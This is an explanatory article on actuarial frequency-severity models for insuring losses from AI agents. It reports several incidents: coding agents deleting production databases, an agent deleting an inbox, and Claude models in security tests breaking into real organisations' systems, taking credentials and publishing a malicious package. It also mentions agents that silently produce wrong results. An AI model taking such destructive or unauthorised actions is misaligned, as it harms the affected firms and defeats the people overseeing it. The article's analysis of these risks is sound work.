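# Frequency and severity models for losses from AI agent incidents

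## How frequency and severity combine into an expected loss

To estimate future losses, insurers and banks first estimate how often loss events occur (frequency) and how much one event costs (severity). They then combine the two into a range of possible totals for the coming year. This method is routine for building fires and car crashes. It is much less clear whether it works for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, through software tools or other means, with little or no human review of each step.

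In late April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Nine seconds later the live data and the backups on that volume were gone, and about 30 hours of disruption followed. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, the hosting company. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine with the widest permissions Railway offers, and Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion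 at once. Railway later recovered everything from offsite copies that it keeps in case its data centres fail.

Other agents have made similar mistakes with different results. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A year later, the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) described how Claude Opus 5 confused a working environment with a test one and destroyed a database that could be only partly restored from backups. An insurer covering a thousand firms that give coding agents access to their databases would need to estimate the expected cost of such events over a year.

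### Exposure, frequency, severity and aggregate loss

The calculation starts from exposure, the amount of activity that can produce losses. For AI agents, an analyst could count tasks, actions, customers or tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads and writes). The number of events means little without such a count, since a hundred deletions in ten thousand tasks is a rate a thousand times higher than a hundred deletions in ten million.

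Frequency is the number of loss events in a period, or per unit of exposure. Write N for the number in the coming year. Severity is the cost of one loss event, and X1, X2 and so on stand for the costs of the individual events. Nobody knows any of these in advance, so the model treats them all as random. The aggregate loss is the sum of all losses in the period:

S = X1 + X2 + … + XN

S is zero in a year without events. *GEMAct* (2023), a paper on actuarial software, calls this equation by its common name, the frequency-severity loss model. Actuaries also call it the collective risk model because it adds up the losses from all events in a portfolio, regardless of which contract each came from. The open actuarial textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) contrasts it with the individual risk model, which adds up the losses on a fixed number of contracts, many of which have no loss.

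Separating frequency from severity is useful because different factors affect each one. In the textbook's examples, a company that relaxes its underwriting gets more claims but not larger ones, while inflation raises the cost of each claim without changing the number of claims. A similar distinction applies to PocketOS. After the deletion, Railway put a 48-hour delay on all deletions through its API. Agents can still issue the deletion command as often as before, so the delay doesn't change frequency, but the typical loss should fall to the effort of noticing the mistake in time. The founder of PocketOS asked instead for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, which would lower frequency.

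### The expected total and its spread

Let μ be the expected cost of one event. If exactly n events happen, the expected total is nμ. The number of events is itself random, so the next step is to average nμ over all the values that N can take. The constant μ comes out in front, which leaves

E[S] = E[N] × E[X]

or, in words, expected loss equals expected frequency times expected severity. This step needs an assumption: the average cost of an event must be the same in years with many events as in years with few. Textbooks usually assume more, namely that the number of events and their costs are fully independent and that the costs are independent of one another. The mean does not need that much.

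Multiplying the average number of events per year by the average yearly severity gives the expected loss only if severity is uncorrelated with the number of events. Suppose half of all years are quiet, with 50 events averaging $40,000, and half are busy, with 150 events averaging $80,000. The average count is 100 and the average of the two yearly severities is $60,000, so their product is $6 million. But quiet years cost $2 million and busy years $12 million, so the expected loss is $7 million. An analyst can correct the mean by averaging severity over all events, which gives $70,000 because most events come from busy years. This does not correct the estimate of how much the total varies from year to year.

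That swing, the variance of S, has two sources. When n events happen and their costs do not move together, the total has variance n × Var(X), which averages to E[N] × Var(X) over all years. On top of this, the expected total nμ itself rises and falls with the number of events. Adding the two parts gives

Var(S) = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × (E[X])²

The stronger assumptions needed here are that the costs of different events are uncorrelated and that neither the average cost nor its variance depends on the number of events. In *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2014) say such assumptions may be quite unrealistic for banks. They give the example of the legal claims that followed poor mortgage underwriting before the financial crisis. The claims were not independent of one another, and their number was linked to their size. A fault in one model that many firms use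 could violate these assumptions for AI agents in the same way.

### Counting the events

For N, most modellers begin with the Poisson distribution, which puts the chance of exactly k events at

P(N = k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The Poisson distribution has a single parameter, λ, which is both its mean and its variance. It describes the number of events that occur independently at a constant rate. It also approximates the number of failures in a very large number of trials that each have a very small chance of going wrong, which makes it a natural first model of agents at work. If agents carry out ten million tasks in a year, and each task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a costly mishap, then the number of mishaps, N, is very nearly Poisson with λ = 100. λ is proportional to exposure, so twice as many tasks at the same rate per task give λ = 200.

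Ames and colleagues call the treatment of frequency largely uncontroversial among banks, but think modellers have perhaps given too little attention to clustering. Events often arrive in bunches. A faulty update to a coding agent might cause thirty deletions in one week and none for months afterwards, which makes the yearly count vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Statisticians call such counts overdispersed and usually model them with a negative binomial distribution instead. Its parameters, r and β, give a mean of rβ and a variance of rβ(1 + β), so the variance exceeds the mean whenever β is above zero. This distribution can arise when the rate of a Poisson distribution varies at random between years or between customers, following a gamma distribution.

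Claim frequency can vary widely between customers. In the first chapter of *Loss Data Analytics*, Edward Frees describes a Wisconsin fund that insures the property of local governments. In 2010 its 1,110 policyholders made 1,377 claims, an average of 1.24 each. Under a Poisson distribution with that mean, about 29 percent of policyholders would make no claims, but 64 percent made none. One policyholder made 239 claims, which is enough by itself to push the variance of the counts above 50, about forty times the mean.

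### A year with thin-tailed losses

If the cost of an event in the portfolio with λ = 100 follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $60,000, the chance that an event costs more than x dollars is e^(−x/60,000), which shrinks quickly as x grows. About one event in 150 costs more than $300,000, and about one in 22,000 costs more than $600,000.

The expected aggregate loss is 100 × $60,000, or $6 million. With Poisson counts, the variance is λ × E[X²], and for an exponential severity E[X²] is twice the square of the mean. The standard deviation of the yearly total is therefore about $850,000, or 14 percent of the expected loss. The total falls between $4.4 million and $7.7 million in roughly 19 years out of 20. It stays near its mean because a hundred moderate losses seldom all turn out large in the same year. With 10,000 events a year, the standard deviation would be only 1.4 percent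 of the mean.

Clustering makes the total loss somewhat more variable. If the count follows a negative binomial distribution with the same mean of 100 but a variance of 1,000, the expected loss remains $6 million, but the standard deviation rises to about $2 million.

### Why the mean is not enough

An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would lose money in nearly half of all years even if it had no expenses. Insurers therefore add margins to the expected loss for risk, expenses and profit, as *Loss Data Analytics* describes. They also hold capital, which is money in reserve for a year far worse than average, but they can't tell from the expected loss alone how bad such a year could be.

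Value at risk is the loss that the yearly total exceeds with a stated small probability. At the 99.9 percent level, it is the smallest amount z for which P(S > z) is at most 0.001, so the insurer should expect a larger loss about once in 1,000 years. Expected shortfall, also known as CVaR, is the average loss in a stated fraction of the worst years, here 0.1 percent, so it also reflects how far losses exceed the value at risk. In the thin-tailed portfolio with Poisson counts, the value at risk is about $8.9 million and the expected shortfall about $9.2 million. An insurer with $7 million of premium left after expenses could cover that average loss with $2.2 million of capital.

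Such figures rarely come from a simple formula. Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, reviews several numerical methods, of which simulation is the easiest to set up. To simulate one year, the computer draws a number of events from the frequency distribution, draws a cost for each event from the severity distribution, and adds up the costs. Shevchenko recommends simulating at least 100,000 years to estimate a 99.9 percent value at risk. With exactly 100,000 yearly totals sorted from smallest to largest, the 99,901st is the estimate of value at risk, and the average of that total and all those after it estimates the expected shortfall.

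### What a heavy tail changes

The same 100 events a year can average $60,000 with a different spread of costs. For example, 999 events in every 1,000 might cost about $30,000 and the remaining one $30 million, perhaps because no backup survived and the firm's customers sued. The expected aggregate loss is still $6 million, but hardly any year's losses are near that figure. About nine years in ten have no large event and cost around $3 million, while the rest cost more than $30 million. Slightly more than four years in 1,000 have two or more large events, so the 99.9 percent value at risk rises from $8.9 million to about $63 million. An insurer that watched this portfolio for ten years would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no large event, in which case it would estimate the expected loss at half its true value.

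A heavy tail has this feature at every scale. A severity distribution has a heavy tail when the chance of very large losses falls more slowly than exponentially, so a $300 million event is rarer than a $30 million one but much more likely than an exponential curve would predict. Shevchenko works through a case with 100 expected events a year and lognormal severities, which means that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. If that case is rescaled to an average of $60,000 per event, half of the events cost less than about $8,100, while the standard deviation of the yearly total is $4.4 million, compared with $850,000 in the exponential example. A bell curve is a fair approximation to the yearly total when tails are thin, but in Shevchenko's case it is a poor one for extreme years.

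This can happen with real claims too. Between 2009 and 2010, the Wisconsin fund's claims per policyholder rose only from 1.22 to 1.24, but average severity rose from $4,572 to $20,452 because of one claim of more than $12 million. When tails are even heavier, the largest loss can dominate the total no matter how long the record is.

### From insurers to banks to AI agents

Actuaries have long used frequency and severity to calculate how much money an insurer needs to stay solvent. Banks adopted the technique, which they call the loss distribution approach, when the international Basel II rules let them calculate their own capital for operational risk. This risk covers losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) lists examples of such losses, including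 the £1.3 billion of trading losses with which one rogue trader bankrupted Barings in 1995 and the €4.9 billion that Société Générale lost through unauthorised trades in 2008. A coding agent with an account-wide token is more like an employee with too much access than a careless driver, so the banks' experience is probably a closer precedent than the insurers'.

Estimating the expected cost of serious losses requires a cost per event and a rate per unit of exposure. Insurers usually get these from their own files, where policy records give exposure and claims records give N and the X's. For AI agents, the nearest substitute is often a public list of incidents, which may not supply either. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage with significant data loss. The summary in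 the separate AI Incident Database mentions that Railway helped to recover the data. Neither summary gives the financial cost of the event or the number of similar tasks that agents finished that week without deleting anything.

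## What counts as an AI agent loss, and what the records contain

To estimate E[N] and E[X] for AI agents, an analyst must first define an event. An incident is an event in which an AI agent's action caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, or caused far less than it could have. A loss model also requires a monetary value for the harm and a party that bears it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, lists several conditions that make a risk easier to insure, including that losses have a definite time, place, amount and cause. Some of the best-known agent mishaps lack a definite amount, a definite cause or both.

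### One event or many

In early 2026 the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted the email inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The actuary James Li calls the deletion irreversible in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. If the mail provider had restored every message the next day, Yue would still have been without her email for a day, so the deletion would count as an incident with a small loss. It would also count as a near miss, because losing the messages permanently would have been far worse.

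Using the same rule for frequency and severity matters more than whether the data include such cheap events. Suppose a portfolio has 100 events a year averaging $60,000, and 40 of them are quick restorations that cost $500 each. Leaving those out gives 60 events averaging about $99,700, and lowers the expected annual loss only from $6 million to $5.98 million. But if an analyst takes the count from a public list that includes restorations, and the average cost from insurance claims that leave them out, they will multiply 100 by $99,700 and overstate the expected loss by about two-thirds.

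A faulty update is harder to count because it can harm many customers at once. Suppose one update to a coding agent deletes data at 500 customers and costs each of them $20,000. An analyst could record one event of $10 million or 500 events of $20,000. If such an update happens once in ten years on average, the expected loss is $1 million a year either way, but the standard deviation of the annual loss differs. It is about $141,000 if the analyst models an average of 50 independent $20,000 events a year, and about $3.2 million if the analyst models a single $10 million event every ten years on average. The 500 losses arrive together, so an insurer that covers all the customers should use the larger figure.

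Insurance contracts require the same decision, because deductibles and limits often apply per event. Suppose the agent's vendor is liable to all 500 customers. If its policy has a $25,000 deductible per event, its insurer pays almost $10 million if the losses count as one event and nothing if they count as 500. With no deductible and a limit of $1 million per event, the insurer pays $1 million for one event and the full $10 million for 500. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. The traditional tests are based on closeness in time and place, which helps little when the same fault appears on servers all over the world. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts specify what links losses into one event, for example by stating whether similar false outputs caused by one bad dataset are a single loss.

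Public databases also have to decide what counts as one incident. In its roundup for August to October 2025, the AI Incident Database described work to make its entry 1236 a central entry for reports of Quantum AI, an investment fraud that began around 2020 and has spread across many countries. Years of separate frauds would then count as one incident, the same as the PocketOS entry, which covers nine seconds. If records gave each cause one identifier and listed the cost to each victim, an analyst could count by cause or by victim.

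Anthropic's disclosures between July and September 2026 are difficult to count and to price. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In three incidents, spread over six runs, a model did so and broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompts had described the test environment as a simulation without internet access. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials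 to get further into its infrastructure.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The record can be counted as four incidents or seven runs, and a count of victims would include 15 machines affected by the PyPI package alone. An analyst who counts causes might record a single event, because one outside partner had built all four test environments. The total also depends on which cases are included. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) keeps separate a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in August, in which testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.

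Some of the harm can be measured in money, such as what a company spends to replace its passwords, hire investigators and notify its customers. Several hundred rows of exposed data may cost nothing until somebody misuses them or sues, and then the cost may be large. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the break-ins, so they would have had no loss to report without Anthropic's search of its own logs.

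### Customers, tasks, actions or tokens

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, almost entirely because its denominator is larger. The wider search included many transcripts from tests unrelated to hacking, where a break-in was much less likely.

The choice of unit can also reverse a trend. The figures below describe an imaginary insurer whose customers double in number, use agents more, and give them longer tasks that need more reasoning.

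| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change in loss events per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss events | 100 | 400 | |
| Customers | 1,000 | 2,000 | up 100% |
| Tasks | 10 million | 80 million | down 50% |
| Actions | 200 million | 4 billion | down 80% |
| Tokens | 100 billion | 8 trillion | down 95% |

All four rates are correct, but they lead to different forecasts. If the number of customers stays the same in the third year and token use doubles, the forecast is 400 events using the rate per customer and 800 using the rate per token. The best unit is the one for which doubling the exposure doubles the expected number of events.

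Insurers usually measure a business by its revenue or headcount. Trout and colleagues consider this crude for AI agents, since a firm that sometimes uses a tool to summarise documents has a very different exposure from one that runs many autonomous customer service agents. They would prefer to measure usage directly, for example by counting tokens or calls to a model. They add that usage tends to jump when a company moves from a pilot to full production, which an annual questionnaire could easily miss.

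Usage measures also change in meaning over time. Models that reason at length can use many times more tokens for a small gain in performance, so the loss rate per token can fall even if agents are no safer. Tasks are also an unstable unit because, by one estimate, the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. For deleted databases, a better unit might be the number of actions that can delete or overwrite something. Model providers could count these actions from agent traces, the step-by-step logs of an agent's work, which could also be used for pricing. Outsiders rarely have these logs, so most public estimates rely on users, tokens or spending.

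### What the public databases hold

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public list, covers far more than agents. By September 2026 the incident numbers on its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1,697. Incident 1,697 concerns a former police officer in California who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. According to an analysis by the news site Cybernews, reported by TechRound (2026), 179 of the 346 cases the database logged in 2025 involved deepfakes. In most of these cases a person used an AI tool to deceive somebody. An insurer of AI agents would count few of them as losses, because no agent went wrong.

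The OECD runs its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to give governments evidence for AI policy. Users can filter its entries by type of harm, level of harm and the autonomy of the system, but not by cost. The autonomy filter should help separate agents from other software. A third source, the AI Incident Tracker, sorts reports using a taxonomy of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025) notes that the tracker takes these reports from a crowdsourced database. That database is the AI Incident Database, so adding its count to the tracker's would count the same events twice.

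This sorting can show which harms people report more often. In a similar analysis, TIME found that reports of malicious actors using AI had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. But estimating a severity distribution requires cost data, and Trout and colleagues say public databases rarely if ever give exact dollar amounts, as far as they know. They expect severity estimates to come from insurers' private files and from the known costs of similar incidents without AI, such as data breaches.

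In October 2026, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) drew attention to a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI "barely register". Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation had published the study, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, on 16 September. They read the policy forms that US insurers file with regulators and compared them with AI incident databases, federal lawsuit records and state laws (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). Their main finding is that most insurers neither cover nor exclude AI losses explicitly in those forms.

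The 713 incidents are the generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database. Of these, 599 (84 percent) concern misinformation and deepfakes, and the other 114 range from bad advice by chatbots to deleted databases. The 249 lawsuits are generative AI cases from the Database of AI Litigation. In 150 of them (60 percent), the plaintiffs allege that developers violated intellectual property or trained their models improperly, so these disputes concern how a company built a model rather than what the model did. Hinton also cites RAND's caution that not all incidents in these databases have been confirmed. RAND sorts the cases by six root causes, such as model error, security vulnerabilities and fraud. None is specific to agents, and a deleted production database would presumably be classed as model error, as would a chatbot's wrong answer.

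Even counts of lawsuits vary widely by source. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) covers a report by MIT, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and the company Testudo, which found more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Patent and copyright claims make up only 23 percent of them. Trout and colleagues searched a litigation database at George Washington University for generative AI and related terms and kept 217 cases. An insurer that based its frequency estimate on one of these lists could be off by a factor of three, even before separating out the cases that involve agents.

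### Whether incidents grow more slowly than usage

No absolute rate was available, so Trout and colleagues asked whether AI incidents or AI usage had grown faster between 2023 and 2025. They wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They divided each data series by its 2023 value, so that every series starts at 1, then averaged the incident series into one index and the usage series into another.

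The incident index has four parts. Two are the number of generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database and the number of lawsuits over generative AI systems. The other two come from the safety disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic, and include content that OpenAI moderated, accounts that Anthropic banned, and reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, tokens processed across providers, and business spending on access to models. Spending counts double to offset the weight of consumer data in the other measures.

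Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 times its starting level, growing roughly 100 percent a year, while the usage index rose to 19.26 times its starting level, growing roughly 350 percent a year. The ratio of incidents to usage therefore fell by about 80 percent.

The authors tested this result by leaving out parts of the data. When they removed any one series, the ratio still fell, to between 11.2 and 30.9 percent of its 2023 level. When they removed two at a time, it fell in 35 of 36 combinations. It rose sharply in the other, which left out the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits. The authors attribute this partly to missing 2023 data in the company disclosures, the only incident data left in that version of the index. This explanation is fair, but it also means the decline rests on media reports and court filings. In the one comparison within a single company, OpenAI's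 moderation actions grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions to messages fell by only about an eighth.

These tests show that the result does not depend on one source, but not that the sources measure the right thing. The paper acknowledges that the incident index mixes actual harms with prevented misuse and untested legal claims. Companies that invest more in detection find more violations, which raises the index. The AI Incident Database probably misses a growing share of events as AI failures become too ordinary for the news, which lowers the index. A drop from 50 percent to 10 percent in the share of incidents recorded would be enough to produce the whole decline. The paper also notes that it has only three yearly values and that businesses keep an unknown number of failures to themselves. It calls its conclusion "directional but not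 definitive".

The index is even weaker for AI agents because it mostly tracks deepfakes, banned accounts, abusive content and copyright suits. It also doesn't measure cost. If incidents per unit of usage fell by 80 percent but the average cost of an incident rose fivefold, expected losses per unit of usage would stay the same. Trout and colleagues believe that the worst losses are growing, from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. An insurer's total payout also depends on the total number of incidents, which nearly quadrupled in two years according to this index.

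### Losses that nobody notices or labels

Unlike a program that crashes, an agent may appear to work normally while it produces plausible but wrong results. Trout and colleagues call this a silent failure. An agent that entered slightly wrong prices into a company's orders for six months could cost more than one that deletes a database in nine seconds, yet it might never appear on any list of incidents. Silent failures make the recorded frequency too low. They also make losses hard to date and count, because six months of wrong prices could be one loss or thousands. Selective reporting leaves out other events that people did notice.

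Some AI losses reach insurers as other types of claim. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in the insurer Allianz's annual survey, but AI is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz says this is because many AI losses are claimed under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' liability insurance, and most insurers do not yet have systems to track them. Employees also use AI tools without approval, which makes it hard to trace a loss to the software. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI claims, says the confirmed losses are almost certainly only a small part of the total.

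Mislabelling AI agent losses distorts an insurer's estimates more than its accounts. If an agent leaks customer records and the claims department files the case as an ordinary data breach, the payment still appears in the company's total. But it is added to the claim count N and aggregate loss of the cyber business instead of the AI business, which then looks safer than it is. An insurer that used those figures to price a new policy for agents would charge too little.

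Better logs would help, though they do not always establish the cause. Li describes the audit trail in the OpenClaw cases as thin. Anthropic had full transcripts of its incidents and still changed its explanation. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, after rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts, it concluded that they had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The misconfigured internet access was part of the cause in both accounts. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now. A policy with that exclusion might have covered the incidents under Anthropic's July explanation, but not under its September one.

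### What a clean record can prove

Most insurers and most users of agents have no serious event on file at all. Such a record still puts a limit on the risk. Let p be the chance that one exposure, for example one task, produces a serious event. If n exposures are independent and share the same p, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5 percent:

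(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 clean tasks, the upper bound on the risk per task is 0.3 percent. If the true risk were higher, a clean record this long would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The 3/n shortcut gives a slightly high bound when n, the number of tasks, is small. For ten tasks it gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent.

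An insurer whose customers completed ten million tasks last year without a serious event can therefore put the risk below three in ten million per task. At the same volume, that still allows for an average of up to three serious events a year. If each event cost $30 million, the expected annual loss could be anywhere from zero to $90 million. To lower the bound to one event in ten years, the insurer would need 300 million tasks without a serious event, which would take thirty years at that volume.

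The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed any serious event. If half of such events go undetected, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Anthropic found nothing worse than its four incidents in 481 million transcripts, and dividing three by that number gives an upper bound of one in 160 million. But the transcripts did not all carry the same risk, and the intrusions were clearly not independent. All four incidents arose in test environments from one partner, and four of the seven runs attacked the same company. When the danger is a faulty update that reaches every customer, n is the number of updates. After twenty updates without a disaster, the upper bound on the chance that the next update causes one is about 14 percent, even if agents have completed millions of tasks.

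## Why the largest single loss dominates the total

A record with no serious incidents puts an upper limit on their plausible frequency, but not on the loss that one could cause. When severity is heavy-tailed, the size of that single loss largely determines the total in a bad year.

Take the earlier portfolio, with 100 events a year that average $60,000, and let severity follow a Pareto distribution. The simplest version has a minimum loss m and a tail index α, and for any x above m the chance that an event costs more than x is

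P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

When α is greater than 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1). With m = $10,000 and α = 1.2, this gives $60,000, so the expected annual loss is still $6 million. Half of all events cost less than about $17,800. The value 1.2 is only an illustration for AI agents, although it lies within the range researchers have found for operational losses at banks.

### One large loss or several moderate ones

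Suppose two events together cost $10 million. If severity is exponential, a total this high is unlikely, but every split of it is equally likely, so the smaller loss makes up less than a tenth of the total in only one case in five. With the Pareto severity above, the smaller loss makes up less than a tenth in more than 99 percent of cases. One huge loss nearly always accounts for most of the total, because a second large loss would be another rare event.

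Distributions that behave in this way are called subexponential. Formally, if X1, …, Xn are independent losses from such a distribution, then for any n of at least 2

P(X1 + … + Xn > x) / P(max(X1, …, Xn) > x) → 1 as x → ∞

For losses with a subexponential distribution, the chance that the sum exceeds a very large amount is almost the same as the chance that the largest loss alone exceeds it. For exponential losses, the ratio of the first chance to the second grows without limit as the amount increases. *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (Peters, Targino and Shevchenko, 2013) lists the Pareto, the lognormal and the heavier-tailed Weibull distributions as subexponential. A few heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential, but modellers rarely use them.

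The next step is to find the chance that the largest of n losses exceeds x. Write F(x) for P(X ≤ x). All n losses stay at or below x with probability F(x)^n, so the largest exceeds x with probability 1 − F(x)^n, which is close to n × P(X > x) when x is large. The sum of n losses therefore exceeds x with about the same probability. Averaging over the possible values of N gives

P(S > x) ≈ E[N] × P(X > x)

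This average is valid only if very high event counts are rare enough. Peters and colleagues justify it with Kesten's bound. For any ε above zero, there is a constant K such that the sum of n losses exceeds x with probability at most K(1 + ε)^n × P(X > x). The factor (1 + ε)^n grows quickly with n, so its average over N must be finite for some ε above zero. The Poisson and negative binomial distributions meet this condition. If N had a heavier tail than X, the worst years would instead be those with a very large number of ordinary losses, which is conceivable when many customers depend on one model.

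### The single-loss approximation

In 2005 Böcker and Klüppelberg, in *Operational VaR*, used this relationship to derive a formula for value at risk. For level p, they set the approximate P(S > x) equal to 1 − p, which gives

E[N] × (1 − F(x)) = 1 − p

and solving for x gives the single-loss approximation:

VaR_p(S) ≈ F⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/E[N])

Here F⁻¹(q) is the amount that a single loss stays below with probability q. With 100 events a year and p = 0.999, the once-in-1,000-years total is roughly the amount that one event in 100,000 exceeds. For the Pareto distribution, the formula becomes m × (E[N]/(1 − p))^(1/α), which in the example is $10,000 × 100,000^(1/1.2), or about $147 million. The once-in-1,000-years total for the exponential portfolio was $8.9 million.

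Expected shortfall grows even more. Under a Pareto tail, it is about α/(α − 1) times the value at risk, or about six times when α = 1.2. The worst 0.1 percent of years would cost nearly $900 million on average, compared with $9.2 million in the exponential portfolio.

The body of the severity distribution doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose better backups and deletion delays prevented every event that costs less than $100,000. That would remove 94 percent of events and 37 percent of the expected loss, but it would lower the once-in-1,000-years total by only about 1.5 percent. A vendor could therefore correctly report that it had eliminated almost all incidents, while its insurer still needed nearly as much capital as before.

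Frequency affects the value at risk only through its mean, so clustering matters little at this level. Doubling either the number of events or the length of the period raises the value at risk by 78 percent. Böcker and Klüppelberg show that with Pareto losses, the one-year value at risk should be multiplied by the number of years to the power 1/α, which gives about $1 billion for ten years. Many risk managers instead multiply by the square root of the number of years, which would give $464 million.

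In most years, the largest loss is far smaller. Its most likely size in the example, where α = 1.2, is about $280,000, and the value at risk is 524 times as large. Böcker and Klüppelberg calculate that this multiple rises to 2,000 at α = 1 and 15,496 at α = 0.8. They suggest that an experienced risk manager could estimate the value at risk by guessing the most likely largest loss and multiplying it by the appropriate factor. This avoids the need to collect decades of annual maxima, but the risk manager still needs a value for α, and lowering it from 1.2 to 1.0 nearly quadruples the factor.

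### Adding the other losses

The single-loss approximation leaves out the rest of the year's events. If one loss reaches $147 million, about a hundred ordinary ones will probably occur as well. Böcker and Sprittulla proposed adding their average cost in 2006, and later authors refined the idea into

VaR_p(S) ≈ F⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/E[N]) + (E[N] + D − 1) × E[X]

where D is the variance of N divided by its mean. For Poisson counts D is 1, so the correction is simply the expected annual loss of $6 million, and the total comes to about $153 million. With a negative binomial count that has a variance of 1,000, D is 10 and the correction rises to $6.5 million. The same clustering more than doubled the standard deviation of the exponential portfolio, but here it adds about half a million dollars to a figure of $153 million.

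Hernández, Tejero and colleagues (2012) derive a more careful correction in *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables*. They split the total into the largest loss and everything else, start from the percentile of the largest loss, and add the expected sum of the others given that none of them is larger. This replaces the mean E[X] with the average cost of events no larger than the single-loss figure. In the example that average is about $51,000, because events above $147 million make up about 15 percent of the mean.

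The table compares the methods for the Pareto example, in millions of dollars.

| Level | Single loss only | Plus ordinary mean | Plus capped mean | Accurate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (once in 10 years) | 3.2 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 99% (once in 100 years) | 21.5 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| 99.9% (once in 1,000 years) | 147 | 153 | 152 | 152 |

At the 90 percent level, the uncorrected formula gives a figure below the median annual loss of about $4 million. The approximation relies on one large loss dominating the year's total, which isn't yet the case at this level.

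The single-loss formula can also fail at the 99.9 percent level if the tail is too light. Shevchenko tests it on the lognormal case from earlier and on a version with a lighter tail, both rescaled here to the same $60,000 average. In the earlier case σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss, is 2, and the accurate value at risk is about $47.5 million. The formula gives $41 million, and adding the mean annual loss brings it to within 1 percent. With σ = 1, the accurate figure is nearly $10 million. The uncorrected formula puts this once-in-1,000-years total at $2.6 million, less than half of an average year's loss, and even the corrected formula falls more than a tenth short. Lognormal losses are subexponential for every σ, but that property describes only the limit for extremely large losses, and a moderate lognormal tail can be far from that limit at the percentiles insurers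 use.

Hernández and colleagues find that, across several distributions, errors are larger when tails are lighter, percentiles are lower and events are more numerous. The further correction terms they derive improve the estimate up to a point, after which adding more makes it worse. In simulations by Peters and colleagues with lognormal losses, even a corrected approximation performs poorly below the 95th percentile.

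The ordinary mean correction becomes far too large as α falls towards 1, because E[X] grows without limit although the value at risk does not. At α = 1.01, the example's correction would be $101 million with the ordinary mean and about $11 million with the capped mean. *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions* (Opdyke, 2017) gives worse cases. For 25 events a year and a loggamma severity with a tail index just above 1, the usual formula produced $40 billion, while a simulation of one billion years gave about $23 million. When an analyst runs thousands of estimates automatically, a single value like this is enough to ruin the average.

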